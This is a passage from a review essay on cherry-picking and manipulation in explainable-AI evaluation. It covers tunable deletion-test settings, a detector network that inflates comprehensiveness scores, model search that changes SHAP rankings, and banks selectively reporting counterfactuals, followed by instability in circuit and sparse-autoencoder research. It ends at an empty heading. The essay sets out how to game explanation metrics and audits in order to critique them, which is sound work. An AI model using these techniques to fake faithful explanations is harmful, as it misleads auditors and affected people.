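Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, measured how much this freedom matters for the deletion test, where a lower score is better. The test leaves at least four settings open:

- the patch size, meaning how many pixels to replace at each step (small patches make the test slow, and large ones make the curve coarse)
- the replacement value
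- normalisation, meaning whether to rescale the importance numbers first, since different methods produce numbers in different ranges
- how to turn the deletion curve into one score, usually by taking the area under it or by correlating the output with the importance of each patch

Wickstrøm and colleagues always used the area. For the other settings they took common choices from the literature: three patch sizes, three replacements (two kinds of noise, and blurring), and normalisation on or off. That makes 18 combinations. (A plain rescaling doesn't change the order of the pixels, so for this metric the number of truly different tests may be closer to nine.)

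They compared LRP, the gradient heatmap (which they call Saliency) and KernelSHAP, the sampled version of SHAP. On 1,000 pictures from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changing only the replacement was enough to change the winner:

| Method | Uniform noise | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | **19.31** |
| Saliency | **20.23** | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP ranks last when pixels are replaced with noise and first when they are blurred. Both replacements are common, so neither would look odd in a paper. A likely reason for the reversal is that most of an MNIST picture is black background, which noise changes a lot and blurring leaves mostly black. If a heatmap ranks background pixels highly, replacing them can therefore lower the network's output quickly with noise but not with blurring.

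Wickstrøm and colleagues then deliberately searched the settings in two ways. In what they call intra-manipulation, they looked for the settings that give a single method its best score. In inter-manipulation, they looked for the settings that most favour one method over its rivals when all are tested in the same way.

Intra-manipulation improved LRP's score on the digits from 25.20 to 7.86, but much of that improvement is probably a change of units. A digit has 784 pixels, so replacing 28 at a time takes 28 steps, and replacing 56 at a time takes 14. Judging by the published numbers, the area seems to grow with the number of steps. If so, doubling the patch size would cut a score of 25.20 to about 12.6 even if the curve kept the same shape. This would matter if someone tested their own method with large patches and copied a rival's score from a paper that used small ones.

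Inter-manipulation doesn't have this problem, because every method in a comparison has the same number of steps. It worked best on a set of 500 chest X-rays, where any of the three methods could win:

| Settings | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour Saliency | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
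| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

Some of these wins are narrow, and the scores come without margins of error. On 100 ImageNet photographs, however, Saliency stayed first whichever method the search tried to favour, although its lead over KernelSHAP shrank from 3.79 to 0.45. Saliency also stayed first on pictures of clothing.

The search may have understated what was possible, however. Averaged over all the combinations, Saliency had the worst rank of the three on ImageNet, which means that another method must have won under some settings. The search maximised a difference between scores and not the favoured method's rank, so it could have missed them. (Wickstrøm and colleagues computed the average ranks because they propose ranking methods across all settings as a remedy.)

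Trying several settings raises the chance of a good score, much as looking through more inputs raises the chance of finding a good example. Suppose three equally good methods each have a one in three chance of winning under any setting. With nine independent settings, the chance that a particular method wins at least once is 1 − (2/3)⁹, or 97%. Real settings overlap, so the true chance is lower, but even three independent settings would give 70%. Other choices, such as removing the least important pixels first or stopping before the whole picture is gone, would add chances to win.

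Metrics with fewer settings give researchers less to choose. Wickstrøm and colleagues point out that localisation metrics usually have one setting or none. Even one setting can matter, though, as the threshold did for the heatmap of the horse.

### A better score for the same explanation

Someone can also raise a score by changing the model. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, did this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the text metrics that remove the highlighted words or keep only those words. Their method relies on the fact that a text with its key words cut out rarely looks like a normal text:

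1. Train a second network, the detector, to recognise whether an input is an original text, only the highlighted words, or a text without its highlighted words.
2. If it is an original text, pass it to the model and return the model's answer unchanged.
3. If it consists of the highlighted words alone, return the expected answer with full confidence.
4. If the highlighted words are missing, return a confidence of zero for that answer.

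Say a model is 70% confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is a positive review, and 40% confident once the highlighted words are removed. Comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Adding the detector lowers the second confidence to 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the highest value this model could get. The detector changes neither the model's answer for the original review nor the highlighted words.

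On a collection of film reviews, the scores changed as follows:

| Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Highest attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |

The model's performance on the original reviews was the same in every row. With the detector, random highlights scored better than LIME without it. The figures for random highlights are identical on a second dataset, which may be a copying error, but their score also rose on a fact-checking dataset, from 0.04 to 0.91. Sufficiency improved much less on the film reviews, because the ordinary model was already 85.8% confident on average when it saw only the highlighted words.

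A defender of the metrics could argue, I think correctly, that the model with the detector is a different model and that its output does collapse when the highlighted words are removed. But this doesn't justify the metrics, because the two models behave alike on the original reviews and come with the same explanations, so a person who reads those explanations gains nothing from the detector. The scores depend on how a model treats texts with words removed, and its developer can change that almost independently of everything else.

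Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a set of metrics meant to catch explanations that encode the answer in what they highlight. A system might, for instance, highlight a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. EVAL-X uses a separate network, trained on texts with random words hidden, to check whether the highlighted words support the answer. Using nothing about the model except its answer, Hsia and colleagues highlighted the ten words in each review that were most typical of that answer in the training data. The separate network was right 83.7% of the time from those words, compared with 92.5% for the original model. This passed the team's test for explanations that don't encode the answer, which allowed a drop of up to 10%.

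Some researchers now openly train explanation methods on a metric. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train a network to rank pixels for insertion and deletion. At each training step they draw a random number k, keep the k highest-ranked pixels, replace the rest, and reward the ranking if the model's output stays close to the original. The average reward over all values of k is the insertion score. *Learn to Rank* (2026) also trains on insertion and deletion and presents the lack of other assumptions as an advantage.

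This is done openly, so it isn't cherry-picking, but it makes a good insertion score weak evidence that the method is faithful. Training optimizes for whatever the metric rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. Møller and colleagues sensibly report other tests as well, including a stability metric and the weight-scrambling test, and their method does well on them. They also prove that, for every k, the first k pixels in the best-scoring ranking are the best set of k pixels, but only if each larger best set includes the smaller ones. That condition fails when two features are worth 4 points together and nothing apart, while a third is worth 3 alone. The third is the best single feature, but the best pair leaves it out.

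### Choosing the model to get the explanation

In applied research, the person who wants a certain explanation often also chooses the model. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) show in *X-Hacking* how easily this person could search for a model that gives it. They trained a standard model, a random forest, on each of 23 datasets. Then they let ordinary software try alternative models for an hour and kept the more accurate ones. They asked whether the feature SHAP ranked first for the random forest could fall out of the top three.

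For about a third of the datasets, they found no such model in the time available. For a similar share, nearly every more accurate model had different top features. On heart disease data, they could reverse the apparent effect of a patient's height with a model at least as accurate as the random forest. Searching directly for the explanation they wanted was much faster. It found a suitable model for 15 of the 23 datasets within the hour, and for 14 of those in under six minutes.

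The trick works when two features carry much of the same information, because a model can then rely on either. Every SHAP explanation in such a search may be faithful to its own model. But the paper misleads readers by suggesting that the feature doesn't matter in general, when it matters in many equally good models that the paper leaves out. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has done this in practice, and neither Wickstrøm nor Hsia does so for the manipulations they demonstrated. All three studies therefore show that these manipulations are possible, but not how common they are.

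### Changing the criterion afterwards

A provider of counterfactual explanations, such as a bank, usually has several to choose from. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) formally define cherry-picking for this case in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. The provider first specifies which models and explanation methods it uses and how it ranks the results. An explanation is cherry-picked if it is not the top-ranked one under that specification.

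In their example, a woman of 30 with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 asks why she was refused a loan. Five changes would each have got her accepted. The last column gives the straight-line distance from her real details, after each feature has been put on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | **2** | 1.044 |
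| e2 | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| e3 | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | **1.025** |
| e4 | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| e5 | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

If the bank prefers the explanation with the fewest changes, it should report e1, which reveals that the decision depended on gender. If it would rather not report e1, it can look through the list, find that e3 has the smallest distance, and announce that it always reports the nearest explanation. The bank then appears to have followed its own rule. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance, because the bank has left out the criterion it really used.

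The switch is hard to object to because smallest distance is a respectable criterion. It also depends on choices that few applicants would think to question. A change of gender adds as much to the distance as the whole €10,000 range of incomes in the table. If the bank scaled income over a range of €75,000 and changed nothing else, e1 would be nearest again.

The definition makes a vague accusation precise, but it has limits. It doesn't require intent, so a bank whose software stopped searching too early would count as cherry-picking. It also requires someone to fix the criterion before seeing the results. Otherwise, a bank could say that avoiding gender was always part of its criterion, which would make e3 the correct choice by definition.

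### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues then tried to detect selective reporting by an imaginary provider. They used census data, a random forest, and a program called DiCE that finds counterfactuals by swapping in feature values from other people until the model's answer changes. DiCE starts from random numbers, so they ran it with ten random seeds to get ten candidates per person. The provider secretly avoided any explanation that changed sex, marital status or relationship.

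When the provider claimed to report the nearest candidate, an auditor with the model, the seeds and the rule could rerun everything and find nearer ones. When it claimed to report the candidate with the fewest changes, the auditor found no discrepancies in the first 10 cases and 8 in the first 100. Counting changes produces many ties, and a provider can choose among tied candidates to avoid those involving gender without breaking its stated rule.

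If 8% of cases expose the provider, an audit of ten random cases has a 43% chance of including none of them (0.92¹⁰). An audit needs 36 cases to bring that chance below 5%. The conditions here were also unusually favourable to the auditor, who could recreate every candidate the provider had seen.

Next, the team supposed that the auditor doesn't know the seeds. They tried 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the search, running DiCE twice per seed, once with all features allowed and once with the sensitive ones forbidden, and averaged the number of changes over 500 people. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted search needed fewer changes on average than the unrestricted one. This can happen even though a restriction only removes options, because DiCE stops at the first counterfactual it finds, and forbidding some features can steer it away from pointless changes.

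An average score, whether good or mediocre, therefore doesn't show whether a provider cherry-picked its explanations. Hinns and colleagues go further and call cherry-picked explanations statistically indistinguishable from ordinary ones. I agree for a single run, but the claim seems too strong for many runs, because the restricted search didn't do better in the other 75 pairs, and an auditor who could see all 100 would probably notice the pattern. The results also come from one dataset and mostly from one way of running DiCE.

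An auditor who has only the explanations and no information about the procedure can do almost nothing, because some combination of model and method could have produced nearly any set of explanations. One exception is when the provider claims to use a very simple model. For example, a bank might say it adds up separate points for income and gender, while its explanations imply that earning more than €50,000 helps women and hurts men. Adding separate points can't produce that pattern, so the bank must have left something out.

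### Honest flexibility and deliberate concealment

The same selection can happen whether or not the researcher means to mislead. A researcher might improve LRP, test it on MNIST by replacing pixels with uniform noise, and find that it comes last. They might then decide that noise is a poor replacement on a black background and switch to blurring, where LRP comes first. The argument against noise is reasonable, and they may sincerely believe it, but they probably would never have questioned the test if LRP had come first with noise.

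Other fields have studied this problem for longer. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) describes an experiment in which 29 teams tried to answer the same research question. They chose many different analyses and reached conflicting conclusions, which could happen without any dishonesty. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) compares the possible choices to a branching tree with a different result at each leaf. A researcher who plans every choice in advance can't pick the result they like best, but still sees only one of the possible results.

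*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) covers only providers who know about alternative explanations and choose one to conceal something, not explanations that serve the user badly by accident. It describes three ways to do this without changing the model or the data: switch to another explanation method, change the current method's settings, or rerun a method that involves chance until it gives a convenient answer. In its example, ten counterfactual programs are used to explain why a credit applicant was refused. Nine found an explanation, and these varied so widely that the choice of program could bring any feature into a technically correct explanation.

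Goethals and colleagues also use a distinction between cooperative and adversarial settings. Engineers debugging their own company's model benefit from several explanations because they want to find the flaw. A bank facing a discrimination complaint has a reason to pick the explanation that hides any discrimination. I think researchers who compare their own method with its rivals are somewhere in between, because they want to know whether it works, but their paper is easier to publish if it wins.

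Reproducible code helps catch errors and invented numbers, but it can't rule out either kind of selection. If the LRP researcher publishes their code, anyone can run it and get 19.31 with blurring, but they won't see the 25.19 the researcher got with noise unless the researcher chose to include it. The bank's code will likewise return e3 every time, because it selects by smallest distance. Hinns and colleagues point out that reproducing a result shows that the stated procedure could have produced it, but not that it is typical of all the runs someone tried.

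Readers with the code can try other settings to find out how fragile a result is, but they still won't learn whether its author knew it was fragile. A fragile result may come from an honest first attempt, and a result selected from 18 attempts may be robust. Even a published plan doesn't rule out selection if its author ran the tests in private before writing it.

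## Does the problem recur in work on the internals of language models?

A heatmap shows which parts of the input mattered, but not what the network did with them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find that out. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field as the study of a network's inner computations, aimed at translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Much of the work is a search for circuits or features. A circuit is a subset of the network's connections, or edges, that researchers say produces a certain behaviour. A feature, in this field, is a pattern of activity inside the network, not a part of the input, and it corresponds to something recognisable, such as the idea of Texas. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild a layer's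 activity by adding up a few patterns from a list of thousands or millions. They usually name each pattern by reading the texts that activate it most, the same practice that produced the illusion in BERT.

*Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of the field by Tilman Räuker, Stephen Casper and colleagues, calls cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". They say many papers show individual, highly successful applications of a method, often on toy models, which may lead readers to overestimate it. Researchers may also come to favour methods that can only explain the simple parts of a network, because nobody sees them fail on the rest. The survey cites a dozen works in which a method did well on only a fraction of examples. It doesn't count how many papers cherry-pick, so "pervasive" is the judgement of people who had read many of them. Casper, who posts online as scasper, has also complained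 of "a lot of unproductive work on toy problems".

Defenders reply that a young field has to start with case studies, as early microscopists did, and that understanding a small mechanism well can be useful in ways nobody predicts. These are reasons to publish the successes, but not to leave out how often the method fails.

### A disclosed success rate

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported both their successes and a rough failure rate in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a more interpretable stand-in for part of the model, with 30 million features. They then used it to draw a graph for each prompt, showing which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

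One prompt was an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model completes with "Austin". The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a more direct one. To check the path through Texas in the real model, the team suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then completed the prompt with "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it used the intermediate step on this prompt.

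Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. In another case study, they found that the model had picked a rhyme word before it began writing the line, but they saw such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the stand-in may have missed the features. They call their cases existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample".

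If a quarter of prompts succeed, three chosen at random would all succeed only 1.6% of the time, but anyone who tries 50 is almost certain to find three that work. The rate is rough because the team chose which prompts to try and judged what counted as "satisfying". It still gives readers more information than the genomics papers did, which rarely mentioned a failure.

The team also tried to run their confirming experiments only after settling on a case, and they named the features before seeing the results, so they didn't choose cases by whether the experiments worked. They are less careful when they write that the model "routinely" reasons in several steps internally, because existence proofs can't support a claim about frequency.

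### What to put in place of the rest of the network

Circuits also need to be tested for faithfulness. Researchers usually keep the circuit's edges, replace the signals on all other edges, and compare the output with that of the whole model. This is the removal test applied inside the network instead of to the input, and researchers must again choose a replacement value. It can be zero, an average over many prompts, or the signal from another prompt (resampling).

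Miller, Chughtai and Saunders reported in 2024 that scores from such tests are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes, and concluded that a score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit. A good average score can also hide failures on individual prompts.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often such a faithfulness score ranks the worse of two equal-sized circuits higher. For most tasks, they counted a circuit as better if its answers matched the whole model's more often on 100 new prompts. Among circuits that four automated methods had found in pretrained language models, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

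The choice of replacement made a large difference. In one experiment, the team edited a known circuit for the Greater-Than task, in which the model has to complete a date range with a later year. They counted a circuit as better if it gave a later year more often. When they compared the edited circuits with each other, the score was higher for the worse circuit in 4.4% of pairs with resampling and in 53.4% with zeros, about the same as choosing at random. In the pairs ranked wrongly with zeros, the worse circuit gave a later year 25.5 percentage points less often on average.

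These figures need care because Geng's standard for the better circuit also relies on resampling. The test of zeros therefore partly compares two kinds of replacement, rather than comparing zeros with the undisturbed network. Many of the errors with resampling were also small. On Greater-Than, the wrongly preferred circuit was worse by 1.2 points on average, which is close to what chance could produce with 100 prompts. The zero result is harder to dismiss, because a researcher who used zeros to choose between circuits could easily have published one that was much worse at the task.

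### Running the search again

A score is only part of the difficulty, because the search for a circuit also depends on the data and settings. A typical search works as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt and on a corrupted version of it, for example with a name changed.
2. For each edge, swap in the signal from the corrupted run and record how much the output changes. That change is the edge's importance for this prompt.
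3. Average the importance of each edge over many prompts.
4. Keep the edges with the highest averages.

Step 2 is slow because even a small language model has tens of thousands of edges. Most researchers therefore estimate the changes from gradients, using a family of methods called edge attribution patching (EAP).

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the results vary. They used GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. When they computed the exact changes, the importance of an edge varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average. With EAP, the variation was often larger than the average.

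They then repeatedly searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They measured overlap as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, so 1 means identical circuits.

| What changed between searches | Average overlap | Inputs on which the circuit's answer differed from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Random resampling of the same examples | 0.56 | 44% |
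| New examples of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

It is odd that redrawing the same examples changed the circuits more than using new ones. A likely reason is that a resampled dataset repeats some examples and leaves out about 37% of the originals, so it holds less information. (The last row also omits one of the three tasks, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.)

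Changing the settings could have an even larger effect. In one Llama model, two versions of the search found circuits of 28 and 10 edges for Greater-Than. The two circuits shared only three edges, although each reproduced about 80% of the model's answers. A reader who saw only one of them would have had no reason to suspect the other existed.

The team's results for the task of picking the right name in a sentence are weaker evidence. A circuit of six edges and one of nine shared only one edge, but each gave a different output from the model on 69% of inputs, so they can hardly count as rival explanations of its behaviour. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that they treat every edge as equally important, so the circuits may share a stable core that their measure understates.

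### One task analysed in 15,840 ways

Méloux's team mostly varied a few things at a time. Psychologists have a more thorough approach called multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every defensible combination of choices and report the whole spread of results. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applied it to circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. In this task, the model should continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

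Mahale listed seven choices, including the search method, the replacement, the metric and the size threshold, and took every option from published software. Code then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act, giving the circuit's main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale recorded the plan publicly before running the main experiment.

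The plan contained 18,480 combinations. One of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit passed the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced one of nine different statements.

The flip rate is the chance that two different combinations, drawn at random, give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of combinations, n is the number that gave a given statement, and the sum runs over all the statements. Suppose six of ten combinations lead to "early" and four to "late". Then F = 1 − (6 × 5 + 4 × 3)/(10 × 9) = 0.53, so two random analysts would disagree 53% of the time. Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%. With nine equally common statements it would have been 89%, about the highest value possible for nine statements. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the combinations, was that the circuit is distributed and in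 the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that it is sparse and in the late layers.

Mahale then checked how much of the disagreement would remain under stricter conditions:

| Condition | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Everyone uses the same metric | 59.4% |
| The statement no longer mentions size | 57.3% |
| Only circuits with the same number of edges are compared | 27.5% |
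| Same number of edges, and no mention of size | 27.1% |

Agreeing on a metric reduced disagreement more than standardising any other choice, but most of the disagreement remained. The random seed hardly mattered. Comparing circuits of equal size reduced disagreement far more than standardising any of these choices, and Mahale acknowledges that differences in size distort several of the overall figures.

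The published counts suggest that the headline contradiction between early and late layers is largely a contradiction between huge circuits and much smaller ones. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 edges. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 edges or more apparently led to the same statement, "early and distributed", and they account for 87% of its occurrences. Size also affects the overlap between circuits, which was only 4% for the median pair. A circuit of 10 edges can't have an overlap above 0.1% with one of 10,000, and such pairs make up 18% of the total.

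The 27.1% figure mostly reflects two circuit sizes, so it does not represent the disagreement at a typical size. Of the pairs with the same number of edges, 89% consist of two 10-edge circuits or two 10,000-edge circuits. On the full statement, the 10-edge circuits disagreed 45% of the time and the 10,000-edge ones never did. At every size up to 2,000 edges, the flip rate was between 34% and 58%. Randomly chosen edges gave a flip rate of 38.2% when size was held fixed and left out of the statement. The search methods therefore did find something, but their statements were only moderately more consistent than those from random edges.

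A more serious reservation is that the comparison includes some circuits that a careful researcher wouldn't have published. The share of examples that a circuit got right rose with its size from 51%, about what guessing between two names would give, to 95%. A third of the circuits had only 10 edges. Many of these probably passed because the metric was comprehensiveness, which gives a circuit a high score if removing it hurts the model, even if the circuit can't do the task alone. Only 13 of the 3,960 combinations scored by comprehensiveness failed, compared with 78% of those scored by sufficiency, so over half of the circuits that passed were scored by comprehensiveness.

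The grid also weights every combination equally, although researchers use some far more often than others and may never have used many of them. It covers only one small, old model on one task. Mahale has registered a repeat on Pythia-160m, a model of similar size from another family, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. The exact percentage could change a lot, but the finding that competent analysts can reach opposite conclusions with published tools will probably hold, since Méloux's team saw similar instability in larger models.

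### Different circuits for the same computation

Two circuits can share few edges and still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The model receives a string of unrelated words such as A B C D, then some others, then A B C again, and must continue with D. Only the words changed between conditions. They came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a mixture. The team searched for a circuit three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

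The circuits looked specialised. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.366. But circuits from repeated searches within the same band had an overlap of only 0.385, so most of the difference came from the search itself. Tests of what the circuits did gave a clearer answer:

- Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits could not do the task alone. When the team added them to the edges that all the circuits shared, they improved performance on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own.
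- In every model above the smallest, the edges shared by most of the conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.
- Every circuit did better than 100 random circuits with the same number of edges.

Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests were strong enough to detect a real difference. They trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed that the models used different components for each rule, and found that the circuits in these models differed in function as well as structure.

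Mahale used the same team's measures and reached the opposite conclusion, that the circuits in GPT-2 are not interchangeable. Any two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, hardly more than their accuracy alone would predict. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Makou's team kept one search method and one set of settings, changed only the words, and in all but the smallest model got circuits that recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale changed nearly everything except the model and task, and accepted many circuits that barely worked. A low kappa is also weaker evidence of a difference between the largest circuits in the grid than it seems, because they agreed on 92% of examples and kappa therefore depends mostly on whether their rare mistakes coincide. Together,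 the results suggest that good circuits found with similar settings may well be variants of one mechanism, while circuits found with different settings may not be.

A published circuit is one of several that the same procedure could have produced. If a researcher runs the search ten times and reports only the tidiest result, that circuit may still pass every test of faithfulness. Readers could correctly conclude that the circuit works, but they would be wrong to treat its particular edges as the only mechanism. This matters most when a paper bases its explanation on individual edges, and less when it relies only on the core that the different circuits share.

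The way researchers compare circuits can also make them look more similar than they are. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models to predict steps in simple logical proofs and compared a normal model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. They listed the ten highest-scoring attention heads (components that move information between words) in each model. The lists overlapped strongly when the researchers broke ties by a fixed rule, but much less when they broke ties at random. If many of a model's thousand or so heads have the same score and a program always picks the tied heads that come first, two unrelated models will seem to share a circuit.

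### Benchmarks and random controls

A shared benchmark leaves fewer of these choices to individual researchers. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods on fixed tasks and models. According to Makou and colleagues, a version of EAP that averages gradients between the normal and the corrupted input is the best method on average for finding circuits. On their own copying task, however, that family of methods recovered only 2% to 15% of the larger models' accuracy at the circuit sizes they used, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC, an older and slower method that removes edges one at a time. As with heatmaps, a good average rank on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method will do well on a new task.

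MIB also tests whether methods can locate a specific quantity inside a network, such as the digit to carry in a sum. Sparse autoencoder features did no better at this than ordinary neurons. SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues released in the same year, scores sparse autoencoders on eight measures. Its main finding is that improving the usual technical scores, such as how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activity, doesn't reliably make the features more useful in practice. A researcher who reports only those scores could therefore present an improvement that has no practical benefit.

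Sparse autoencoders can be tested with a random control much like the weight-scrambling test for heatmaps. In 2025 Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models whose weights were random numbers, so the models had learned nothing from text. An automated procedure for describing features rated the results about as interpretable as features from trained models. Language has structure of its own, and a random network preserves some of it, just as a random image network preserves the edges in a photograph. A page of features with sensible names is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned those concepts, although the result doesn't show that features from trained models are meaningless. Experiments that change a feature and watch the output, like the swap of Texas for California, are much better evidence.

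In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a common framework for evaluating the field's claims, but they still list benchmarking as an open problem.

### Twenty features or all of them

Sparse autoencoders produce so many features that researchers often test only a sample. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, show that a small sample can be misleading. They used an autoencoder that splits one layer of GPT-2 small into 32,768 features, and trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to tell positive from negative film reviews by those features. They then used SHAP to score how important each feature was to each classifier.

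To test these numbers, Xie and Al-Moubayed raised one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how far the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word shifted. If SHAP identifies the features that matter, those with high importance should cause larger shifts. The table gives the rank correlation between importance and the size of the shift:

| Features tested | Linear classifier | Neural network |
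|---|---|---|
| 20 at random | −0.08 | −0.30 |
| 20 with the highest importance | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| 20 with the most positive SHAP values | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| 20 with the most negative SHAP values | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| All 116 that passed a filter | 0.24 | 0.21 |

For the neural network, the same method looks worse than useless in the first row and excellent in the third, although the model is unchanged. A paper that printed only the 0.77 could also have reported a p-value of 0.0001. The full set of results suggests a weak positive relationship in both columns.

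Much of this spread is expected with a sample of 20. Even if importance and effect were unrelated, the correlation would fall between about −0.44 and 0.44 in 95% of samples. With 116 features, the range shrinks to about ±0.18. When Xie and Al-Moubayed drew ten different random samples of 20, the average for the linear classifier was 0.26, close to the result for all 116, so their first draw had been unlucky. Someone who wanted a particular answer could keep drawing random samples until one gave it, then report only that sample.

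Testing every feature removes that opportunity, but researchers can still choose the settings. For the neural network, the correlation of 0.21 was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. When the researchers raised the feature only at the last word of the sentence instead of at every word, the correlation rose to 0.28 and became significant. The result also doesn't cover rarer features, because each of the 116 had to have a weight in the linear classifier and be active in at least 5% of sentences.

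A check with known answers gave mixed results. When the researchers added a short clause with a sentiment word to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked the features that had changed above unrelated ones 79% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, it did so 52% of the time.

It is also unclear how much of the weak correlation comes from flaws in SHAP. SHAP explained the classifiers, while the experiment measured GPT-2's next-word predictions. A feature can help a classifier recognise a negative review without making GPT-2 any more likely to write "awful". In that case, SHAP's explanation of the classifier would be correct but still score badly.

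## What testing and reporting would reveal average performance?

Researchers can measure how an explanation method performs on a typical input by drawing inputs at random, scoring the explanation of each one, and publishing all the scores. This removes most of their freedom to choose flattering examples, but it doesn't fix a metric that gives high scores to meaningless heatmaps, or stop researchers from trying ten settings and reporting only the best. Each existing proposal fixes only some of these problems, so a paper will usually need more than one.

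### Showing the whole range of results

The easiest fix is for authors to state under the figure how they chose the examples, such as "the first three test images" or "the three best of 500". Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) go further in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. They want researchers who study the internals of neural networks to test random samples or full datasets and to report the negative cases.

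A few random examples leave much uncertain, so readers also need the scores for the whole sample. In *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), who carried out the genomics audit, ask for the mean, standard deviation and percentiles over all test samples. They also want authors who print examples to say how representative those examples are.

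Rao and colleagues developed a way to show the whole range in pictures, which they call AggAtt. It builds on their photograph grids and works as follows:

1. Make a heatmap for the category in one fixed cell of the grid, such as the top left, and repeat this for many grids.
2. Sort the heatmaps by the share of positive importance that falls in the correct cell.
3. Divide the sorted heatmaps into six groups: the best 2%, the next 3%, two large groups of 45% each, then 3%, and the worst 2%.
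4. Average the heatmaps within each group, which gives six pictures per method.

The groups at the ends are small because the methods behaved consistently on most inputs and differed mainly in their best and worst cases. The extended paper, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, also shows individual heatmaps from the best and worst groups. It always uses the one in the middle of each group, so the authors can't pick the most flattering example from either.

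The AggAtt pictures showed variation across inputs that a single average would have hidden. In the grids with cut connections, RISE localised well on about half of the images and produced noisy heatmaps on the rest. Every method did poorly on some inputs in the ordinary grids. In many of those cases, the method highlighted features in another cell that the network may have used, so AggAtt shows how often a method scores badly but not whether its explanations are wrong.

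Averaging heatmaps also requires the correct region to be in the same place in every image. In ordinary photographs, a dog can appear anywhere in the frame, so an average heatmap would be a blur. Researchers could instead sort their results by some other score and print the middle example from each group.

### Adding the missing comparisons

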